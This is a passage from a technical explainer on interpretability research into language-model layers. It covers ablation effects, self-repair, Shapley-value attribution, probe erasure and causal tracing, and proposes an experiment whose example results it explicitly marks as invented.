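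Researchers can detect a response by later layers by comparing two measurements. Let y be a score for the answer, such as its logit, and suppose that an ablation changes one layer's contribution from c to r. Following McGrath and colleagues, the two effects are

total effect = y(r, later layers free to respond) − y(c)

direct effect = y(r, later layers fixed at their usual outputs) − y(c)

The total effect and the direct effect are both negative if the layer helped the answer. Measuring the total effect requires running the model a second time with the ablation. The direct effect of skipping a layer can be calculated without a second run because, if the size of the final residual stream is held fixed, it equals the layer's own term in the sum for the logit, with the sign reversed.

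Ablating a layer removes its own contribution to the answer's logit and also the information it passes to later layers, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. Suppose a layer adds 1 to Lima's logit and supplies information that a later layer uses to add another 2. Skipping the first layer has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of −3. In the four-layer model the two effects are always equal, because skipping one layer never changes what the others add.

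McGrath and colleagues tested this expectation on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated the attention and MLP parts of each of the 32 layers separately. At most layers the total and direct effects disagreed, and for most prompts the total effect was smaller. The early layers behaved as expected, with large total effects and almost no direct effect.

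### Taking over and erasing less

McGrath and colleagues use two toy functions to show how a total effect can vanish. An early layer contributes x, which normally equals some value u set by the prompt. A later layer contributes f, and the output is y = x + f. An ablation sets x to 0. The output stays the same under either of these rules:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

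With u = 3, the contributions are:

| | Early layer | Later layer | Output | Later layer after ablation | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both the erasure and self-repair cases, the direct effect is −3 and the total effect is 0, so the total effect alone can't distinguish them. Under erasure, the early layer's contribution never reached the output, so the ablation correctly measures how little the layer mattered. Under self-repair, the early layer produced the whole output, but the later layer produces it when the early layer is deleted.

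Later layers can partly compensate for a deleted one. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18 in the Chinchilla model on one prompt, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less after an ablation.

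At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. Nearly all of it came from MLPs that lowered the answer's logit less, so other layers did little to take over the deleted layer's role.

Compensation of 70% could easily determine whether a layer counts as essential. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and that answer leads by 1. Without compensation, deleting the layer would change the model's answer. With 70% restored, the logit falls by only 0.6 and the right answer still leads. This assumes that the rival's logit stays the same. The experiment did not check this, because it tracked only the top answer's logit relative to the average over the vocabulary.

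It is unclear why a model would compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. The researchers who found backup heads in GPT-2 Small suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla also compensates, and it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components and so favor networks that still work without them.

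### Incomplete and noisy repair

Ablating a whole attention layer is a large change, and smaller ablations might have had more predictable effects. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text. Their measure is

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

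Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they had raised the right answer's logit most. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablation still lowered the logit slightly. It also varied greatly between tokens for the same head, from almost none to enough to leave the right token's logit higher than before the ablation. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct the result for a single answer.

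Some of the repair requires no response from any later layer. The final normalisation divides the stream by its size, s, and removing a head usually makes the stream slightly shorter, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. If the new size is s′ and no later part responds, then

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and s/s′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone removes more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

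But rescaling can't restore the original answer, because it never changes which of two tokens has the higher logit. Measuring self-repair on a single logit therefore overstates how well a model preserves its answers.

Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLPs' part in the repair to small sets of neurons. They ablated a head in a late layer of Llama-7B, where each MLP has 11,008 neurons. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron in the final MLP made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Many of these neurons had been making the right token less likely, and did so less after the ablation. Different prompts involved different neurons, which may be one reason the repair is so uneven.

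### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the response known as self-repair is already at work in the undamaged model, although the name suggests a dormant part that switches on when another fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the gap between the logits for "true" and "false".

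The researchers then adjusted the signal from these core neurons gradually. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. A setting of λ = 1 leaves a core neuron at its normal activation, λ = −1 gives it the activation from the paired statement, and λ = 0 puts it halfway between. If a backup switches on when the signal fails, its contribution to the right verdict should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions of most of the later parts they tested followed a straight line:

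contribution = b + γλ

Suppose b is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the normal run, the later part contributes −1, which counts against the right verdict. When λ falls to 0, the same part contributes +0.5. In an ordinary ablation, we would measure a gain of 1.5, which could look like a backup switching on, although the part followed the same rule throughout.

Of the 81 later parts that the core neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two settings in between with a typical error of 9% of the range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in this task. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one-word verdicts and chose parts whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of negative to positive slopes may differ elsewhere.

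They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because the two studies measured different things. Rescaling can noticeably change a large logit while hardly changing what one neuron adds to the gap between two logits.

The backup heads in GPT-2 Small also seem to respond gradually. On sentences where the model must repeat the correct one of two names, three heads do much of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so as a group they were already contributing before the ablation. Their contribution grew as the researchers removed more of the three main heads. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs after the removal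 reduced the lead by a further 0.57, which confirms that their response was helping to preserve it.

Something like erasure also happens between neighbouring layers in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of layers' contributions in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

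Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer causes the next one's correction by changing the strength of the first layer's contribution in the second layer's input. Doubling the contribution made the second layer counteract it more strongly. When the contribution was removed, the second layer added some of it back, especially early in the stack. The response was roughly proportional in between, much as in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment.

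But this can't be the general reason middle layers are easy to delete. GPT-2 models don't show the pattern, yet Lad and colleagues found that these models also keep most of their predictions after losing a middle layer.

### When either layer is enough

Two layers can be redundant even if neither changes its output when the other is deleted. For example, in the version of prompt B where layer 3 subtracts only 1, deleting either layer 1 or layer 2 leaves the answer right, but deleting both makes it wrong. Comparing each layer's direct and total effects would not reveal this redundancy, because both effects are −2, so finding it requires deleting the two layers together.

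Deleting parts together can reveal damage that deleting them one at a time misses. In the GPT-2 Small example, ablating the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every single-part test of the intact model, and differ from it only after the main part is removed.

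A component's contribution can also be too small to change the answer by itself. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that take both images and text, on questions where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 attention heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, ablating any single head was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. Single ablations still reduced the original answer's margin, so many of these cases may reflect small contributions adding up, without any backup.

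The most thorough test on whole layers comes from Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. They grouped the layers of four models, mostly in pairs, and measured the loss on ordinary text after removing every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model), about 53,000 pruned models in all. The sum of the losses from removing each group alone predicted the joint loss less accurately as they removed more groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum was off by 7% on average for two groups and 25% for six. In Qwen3-1.7B, it was off by 21% and 50%.

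Deleting two critical groups of layers, usually among the first in the stack, did far less damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone, because one deletion had already broken the model. Deleting two other groups that were close together did more damage than the sum. This excess almost disappeared when the groups were more than about ten layers apart, so nearby layers may do overlapping work.

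Another possible explanation is that each deletion gives the remaining layers less familiar input, so the next deletion does more harm. But the excess harm remained when Su and colleagues replaced the deleted layers with their average contributions, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Layers that are far apart may hardly interact. Garcia found that removing layer 5 from GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5.1%, removing layer 15 raised it by 5.4%, and removing both raised it by 11.8%. If the two layers did not interact, removing both would raise perplexity by 10.8%, because perplexity is an exponential and the separate increases would multiply. The measured increase is only about one percentage point higher.

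### Dividing the credit

A Shapley value gives each layer a share of the credit that takes combinations into account. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's performance when only the layers in the set S run. For a model with n layers, the value of layer i is

φ_i = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

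The first bracket is the probability that exactly the layers in S come before layer i if all the layers join in random order. It weights the second bracket, which is what layer i adds to S.

Take two layers, either of which is enough, and let v be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both weights are 1/2. Layer 1 adds 1 to the empty set and nothing to a set that already contains layer 2, so

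φ_1 = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

Layer 2 also gets ½. The Shapley value credits both layers, though deleting either one costs nothing. But it gives the same result for two layers that are both needed:

| | Either layer is enough | Both layers are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from deleting layer 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from deleting layer 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from deleting both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

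A Shapley value therefore can't replace single deletions. Only the deletions show whether the model could have managed without one of the layers.

The exact calculation would also take far too long. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, which researchers can test, but it has about 4.3 billion subsets, which would take 136 years at one test per second. Researchers can instead estimate the average from randomly chosen subsets, and the estimate approaches the true average as the sample grows. But most random subsets lack so many layers that the model does no better than chance, so these tests reveal little about any one layer.

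Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, reduced the computation by removing at most four neighbouring parts at a time. They counted the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately, which gives 64 parts in Llama3-8B and about 250 combinations to test. They also studied Llama3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B on six sets of questions about science, reading and common sense. In Mixtral-8x7B, each MLP part consists of several smaller networks.

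A few early "cornerstone" parts dominated. In all three models they included both parts of the first layer, along with one MLP part from the second or fourth. The three highest-ranked parts received 29% of the total credit in Llama3-8B and about 37% in the larger models. Ablating one part at a time gave a similar picture:

| | Average loss of accuracy, cornerstone part | Average loss of accuracy, other part |
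|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 29.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Llama3-70B | 36.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23.5 points | 1.3 points |

In the Llama models, removing a single cornerstone part usually reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. These parts have high Shapley values, but the values don't explain why accuracy falls so far. If later layers can't use an embedding that the first layer hasn't processed, every set of layers without the first one fails, and the first layer gets a high Shapley value whatever it computes.

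The small values for other parts are less informative, because the sampling omits most combinations that could reveal redundancy. Four neighbouring parts span only two or three layers, so these tests would miss the excess losses that Su and colleagues found between groups several layers apart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may bias the estimates.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, run a model with random sets of layers removed, train a small network to predict performance for untested sets, and estimate each layer's Shapley value from the network's predictions. With nine layers removed from Llama-2-7B, their method gave a perplexity of 24.6 on Wikipedia text, compared with 27.5 for a method that removes the least harmful layer at each step. With twelve layers removed from Llama-3-8B, however, their method did much worse on the same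 text, at 305 compared with 127. Estimated Shapley values can thus improve on testing one layer at a time, but they don't reliably identify the best set to delete.

### What a null result licenses

If a model still answers correctly after a layer is deleted, it can produce the answer without that layer, but it may still have used the layer in the original run. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains this in terms of causation. An event is a cause of an effect if the effect would disappear without it, but some causes don't pass this test. When several causes are each sufficient, removing any one of them leaves the effect unchanged, so a search that removes one at a time misses them all.

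Mueller also gives an example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, that resembles erasure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and lives. The hiker would also have lived without the boulder, so survival doesn't depend on it. Once the boulder is rolling, though, survival depends on ducking. The early-exit example in which layer 4 offsets part of what layer 3 subtracts has the same structure. Deleting layer 3 in that example is harmless, but this doesn't show whether layer 4 is essential.

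If a model still answers correctly after a layer is deleted, a researcher who wants to explain how it reached the answer has to check whether later layers changed their contributions and whether the model fails when a possible backup layer is deleted too. Even if the model still answers correctly after the deletion of any pair of layers, three or more layers might compensate for one another's loss, and a 32-layer model has too many combinations to rule that out completely.

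## Is the layer where an answer settles the one whose deletion destroys it?

Most studies measure either where an answer settles or the effect of deleting layers, and they use different models and questions. Chen and colleagues, for example, related late settling to accuracy without ablating any layer. Two experiments on versions of Llama-3.1-8B are similar enough to compare, and their results point to different layers.

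Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens to rank the four option letters of multiple-choice questions after every layer. They looked for the layer at which the model's eventual choice rose most in the ranking, averaged over 100 questions per dataset. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 18 of 32 on three of the four datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the top-ranked letter was correct 25% of the time (chance) before that layer, 45% after it, and 59% after the final layer.

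When Song and colleagues deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and scored MMLU by the probabilities of the options, only the first few layers looked important. The model apparently chooses about as well on average without the layer at which its choice becomes readable. The comparison is loose, because the model versions and questions differ and an average can hide changes in individual answers. But the two results are hard to reconcile if the model makes its choice only at layer 18. Layer 19 might make the choice when layer 18 is missing, or layer 18 might only convert an existing choice into a form the unembedding can read.

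The point where an answer settles can still mark a real change in the computation. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) reports that once the top token is fixed, a model moves on to determining the second-ranked token, and that intervening on its internal states can trigger this switch. This doesn't show that deleting the layer where the switch normally happens would make the model lose the top token.

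### Deleting what a probe reads

One common way to connect readability with deletion starts with a linear probe, trained to read some variable from the residual stream. The researcher then deletes the direction u (a vector of length 1) that the probe relies on:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting a variable leaves its information in place, so the effect on accuracy doesn't establish whether the model needs the variable. Researchers often take a large drop as evidence that it does, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

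Jiang used formal tasks such as Parity, in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd, so the probe's target is the answer itself. In a four-layer Mamba model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, a probe read the answer with an accuracy of 0.987. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe trained on the altered states reached 0.988.

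For example, suppose a state has only two numbers and stores the answer y in both, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting that direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If later layers use the first copy, the model's accuracy collapses even though the answer is still in the state. Accuracy stays the same if they use the second copy, even if the model depends entirely on having the answer in the state.

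Jiang's alternative is iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020. It trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or it has deleted a preset number of directions. Jiang then deletes all those directions at once in the running model and compares the damage with that from an equal number of random directions. The measure is

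relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance)

For a model with 98% accuracy on Parity, where guessing gives 50%, a relative loss of 0.71 means a fall to about 64%.

That was the average loss for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained transformer that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity. Mamba-130M lost 0.89. Deleting random subspaces of the same size caused losses of only 0.024 and 0.013 in the two models. In the four-layer models, deleting one direction had caused a loss of at most 0.049 on Parity and on a permutation task, while deleting the whole subspace caused a loss of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and model design. The earlier null results were therefore weak evidence about whether the models needed the answer at that layer.

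However, the erasure was often incomplete. In the pretrained models, the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, and the loss varied widely between runs. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. One run of the four-layer Mamba model on Parity lost no accuracy even though the probe fell to chance, so the model either stored the answer nonlinearly or didn't need it at that layer.

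Erasing an answer from the residual stream also differs from skipping a layer. The state after layer 10 contains what all ten layers have written, so erasing the answer there removes it regardless of which layers wrote it, while skipping layer 10 removes only that layer's contribution. A large loss after erasure shows that the model depended on the erased directions at that depth, but it doesn't show that layer 10 computed the answer.

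If deleting a layer's information doesn't change a model's behaviour, training a new probe after the deletion is a simple way to check whether the information is really gone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that after one deletion at layer 24, a probe could still read the target with an accuracy of at least 0.91, so it draws no causal conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour. The same caution applies to *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026). Probes could read bracket depth early in its two-layer models, and deleting the corresponding subspaces had almost no effect. If new probes could still read the depth after the deletion, this doesn't show that the models didn't need it. The study has firmer evidence that the models used the identity of the most recent open bracket, because blocking the single attention link that looks it up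 made performance collapse.

### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Jiang also tested every layer of three fine-tuned models, comparing the layer where a probe read the answer best with the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. The table shows the results on a task in which the model reports how many brackets are open. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Model | Last layer | Most accurate probe | Most damaging deletion | Relative loss there |
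|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | Layer 11 | Layer 7 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | Layer 22 | Layer 9 | 0.21 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | Layer 23 | Layer 19 | 0.46 |

The answer was most readable 4 to 13 layers above the layer where the deletion reduced performance most. In Mamba-130M, the probe was 99% accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction there lowered performance by less than 0.01.

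Jiang describes this gap as present in every pretrained model tested, but it appeared only on the bracket task. On Parity and the permutation task, both peaks in Pythia-160M were at the last layer, and in Mamba-130M the deletion did not do clearly more harm than deleting a random direction at any layer. The comparison also used single directions, and Jiang argues that these can't show whether the model needed the answer.

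Part of the gap comes from looking for the layer where the probe is most accurate. In Pythia-160M, accuracy on brackets was already close to its maximum from layer 6 onwards, so tiny differences determined which later layer ranked highest. Settling depth is more like the first layer at which the answer is readable. Jiang also identified this layer, defining it as the earliest one within half a percentage point of the best accuracy. It fell between layers 6 and 10 in Pythia-160M, depending on the fine-tuning run, and between layers 20 and 23 in Mamba-130M. The most damaging deletion was at layer 7 in Pythia-160M, inside that range, and at layer 19 in Mamba-130M, just below it. By this measure, the layer where the answer becomes readable and the layer whose deletion does the most damage nearly coincide, at least in two small models on one formal task.

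### Why the two layers can differ

Some gap between the two layers is expected, because the model must compute a result before it becomes readable. If an answer depends on facts that an early layer retrieves, deleting that layer could destroy the answer, even though the answer only settles in a later layer.

A gap can arise even if no layer uses another's output. Suppose the embedding favours the wrong answer by 4 logits and each of four layers adds a fixed amount to the right answer's lead:

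| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the lead | +3 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Lead after this layer | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Final lead if this layer is deleted | −1.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The answer settles at layer 3, but only deleting layer 1 makes the model answer incorrectly. Layer 1 contributes most of the support for the right answer, and layer 3 adds the last amount needed to put it ahead.

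Essential layers can also come after the settling layer, as layer 2 does on prompt B in the four-layer model.

Information can also remain readable after the model has finished using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions that contained the objects changed the models' predictions, although probes could read the count there only weakly. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions no longer had an effect, apparently because attention had stopped carrying the count to the position that produces the output.

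*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports a similar difference in how a language model represents the size of numbers. The representation was clearest at layer 23, but patching along its direction there had only 1.2 times the effect of a control, compared with four times at layer 5. Even at layer 5, the patch changed the probability by only about 0.03, and later layers may use the number in a way that patching one direction doesn't detect.

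In other cases, readability doesn't single out any layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished spatial problems from logical ones about equally well at every layer of Chameleon-7B, while an intervention along one related direction had its largest effect at layer 5. Deletion can also fail to single out a layer when a concept persists in the residual stream. In *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), deleting a concept from GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models suppressed it about equally well at any layer after the region where it forms, and did the least other damage in late layers. The paper had predicted that the best depth for deletion would be the middle of that region.

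The layers where an answer becomes readable can also match the layers where interventions have the most effect for a trivial reason. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions without using the obvious word, such as "Paris". The logit lens showed the forbidden word only in the last six layers. In runs where the model had obeyed the ban, Rana then replaced the state at the final position with the state from a run without the ban. Replacing it after the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38, while replacing it before layer 18 had almost no effect. However, replacing the state after the last layer always reproduces the other run's prediction, so the larger effect near the end is weak evidence that the last layers produced the word.

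### Finding a fact and editing it

Older research addresses a similar question about changing a model's weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding the layers that carry a fact shows which layer to edit. They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the embedding of the subject, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the normal run and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

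ROME is a method that edits one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the correlation between the tracing results and ROME's success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place to edit, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation in success for tracing to predict. But this can't fully explain tracing's weak predictions. Across several editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

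Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model has stored at others. An edit adds something new, so it can succeed at a layer that had no part in the original answer. They conclude that tracing and editing test different things, and that tracing can still be evidence of where a model carries a fact even if it predicts poorly where an edit will succeed.

Later work mostly supports this separation. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that found the same in other models. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports attempts to make a model more truthful by editing one attention head at a time. For five of 24 randomly chosen heads, the edit worked as well as it did at the heads a probe had selected, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model normally computes something.

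The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt described the tower. A weak match between tracing and editing results may therefore partly reflect unstable tracing.

Some newer studies do find a link between tracing results and editing success. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at layers with larger traced effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation between the two of 0.98 in the model LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Tracing agreed closely with MLP deletion in both models, so disagreement between localization methods doesn't explain the low correlation in Dream.

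### Signs in written mathematics

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, came closer to comparing the layer where an answer settles with the layer whose deletion destroys it, and in larger models. They studied five open-weight models with 14 to 72 billion parameters working out determinants and integrals, where one wrong plus or minus sign can spoil the result. They replayed each model's own solution up to a sign and used the logit lens to measure how much higher the sign it had written scored than the opposite sign after each layer.

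For 70% to 100% of the wrong signs, depending on the model and task, the lead was largest in the last quarter of the layers. Correct signs usually followed the same pattern. Some leads in the Qwen model peaked at the start, but they fell sharply in the middle and became permanently positive only after 95% of the layers. A rule based on the peak would place those signs at the start of the model instead of near the end.

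Agarwal and colleagues then ablated the late MLPs that contributed most to the written sign, using 40 random sets of layers as a comparison. Ablating one MLP at a time mostly had a small effect, but ablating a model's selected MLPs together lowered the lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of the five models. This suggests that several late layers contribute to the lead. A smaller lead need not change the sign, however. In Phi-4, the median lead was 17.8 logits, so even a loss of 7.1 would usually leave the sign unchanged.

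Another intervention shows that the depth at which an answer settles doesn't predict how easily it can be changed. Subtracting one direction from the residual stream reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B's integrals. It reversed almost none in Phi-4, where about 15 layers contributed to the sign. Yet 97% of Phi-4's sign errors on determinants peaked in the last quarter of its layers, the largest share of any model on that task.

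The researchers chose one set of layers for each model and used it for every sign, so their results don't show whether a layer matters more for signs that settled there than for signs that settled elsewhere.

### A direct test

The following experiment would address that question. It is a proposed design, and the results in the table below are invented.

1. Collect several thousand questions with one-token answers that the model gets right by a lead of at least 1 logit.
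2. For each answer, record the layer from which the right token ranks first and stays first, as in Hu's rule. Use both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and keep answers on which they roughly agree.
3. Skip the settling layer, then in separate runs the layers at fixed distances before and after it. Count how many correct answers become wrong.
4. Skip the same layers for answers that settled elsewhere, matched by type of question and final lead.
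5. Repeat everything with mean and resampled contributions in place of zeros.

The fourth step is needed because some layers, such as the first, matter for almost every answer. The quantity of interest is the difference:

excess flips = flip rate for answers that settled at this layer − flip rate for matched answers that settled elsewhere

Answers that settled before the skipped layer and answers that settled after it should be separate control groups. An answer that settled before layer 20 already leads when layer 20 is skipped, so it may survive more easily for that reason alone. Finding enough controls could be difficult in models such as GPT-OSS-20B, where most tokens settle late.

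In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), deleting the direction associated with the answer left 53% of correct answers intact in a Qwen model, 19% in Ouro and none in Huginn. Ouro and Huginn run the same layers repeatedly. As a control in a related test, deleting an unrelated word's direction changed no answers.

Flip rates can't distinguish layers if nearly every answer flips, so the experimenter should also record how much the answer's lead changes. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model trained on Sudoku in which patching changed the top prediction in at least 95% of cases at every layer, but the average drop in the original token's logit ranged from 8.7 to 24.8 across layers.

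Kim found that zero and mean ablation ranked layers similarly but differed in how much damage they did. A positive excess under every method in step 5 would therefore be more convincing than a large one under a single method.

The experimenter should also choose the distances in step 3 before seeing the results, because choosing the most damaging layer afterwards would exaggerate the effect of deletion. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) proposes a related comparison for image classifiers, between the most effective corrections before and after a prediction locks in. It uses the desired output to select the layers for these corrections, which is suitable there because the comparison tests what the lock-in point predicts.

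The table shows five possible outcomes for answers that settled at layer 20. In each cell, the first number is the flip rate for these answers and the second is the rate for matched answers that settled at other layers.

| Invented outcome | Layer 16 skipped | Layer 20 skipped | Layer 24 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% / 5% | 40% / 7% | 5% / 5% |
| B | 35% / 8% | 8% / 7% | 5% / 5% |
| C | 6% / 5% | 8% / 7% | 30% / 6% |
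| D | 30% / 31% | 32% / 30% | 29% / 30% |
| E | 6% / 5% | 7% / 7% | 5% / 5% |

Outcome A would be good evidence that settling helps identify essential layers, although the model would still give 60% of the answers without layer 20. In outcome B, the answers would depend on computation done before they become readable. In outcome C, they would depend on a later layer, perhaps because it counters a push towards a wrong answer. Outcome D would mean that all three layers matter about equally, wherever an answer settles.

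With 200 answers in each group, the difference between 40% and 7% in outcome A would be far too large to attribute to chance, but 200 would be too few to distinguish 8% from 7%. Finding small differences would take many more answers, especially if the experimenter also wanted to compare types of question.

Outcome E could mean that layer 20 contributes little to these answers, or that self-repair hides its contribution. To tell these apart, the experimenter could skip layer 20 again while holding every later layer at its usual output. If many more answers then became wrong, the later layers must have been compensating. If the answers stayed correct, the experimenter could then check for redundancy by skipping layer 20 together with each nearby layer.
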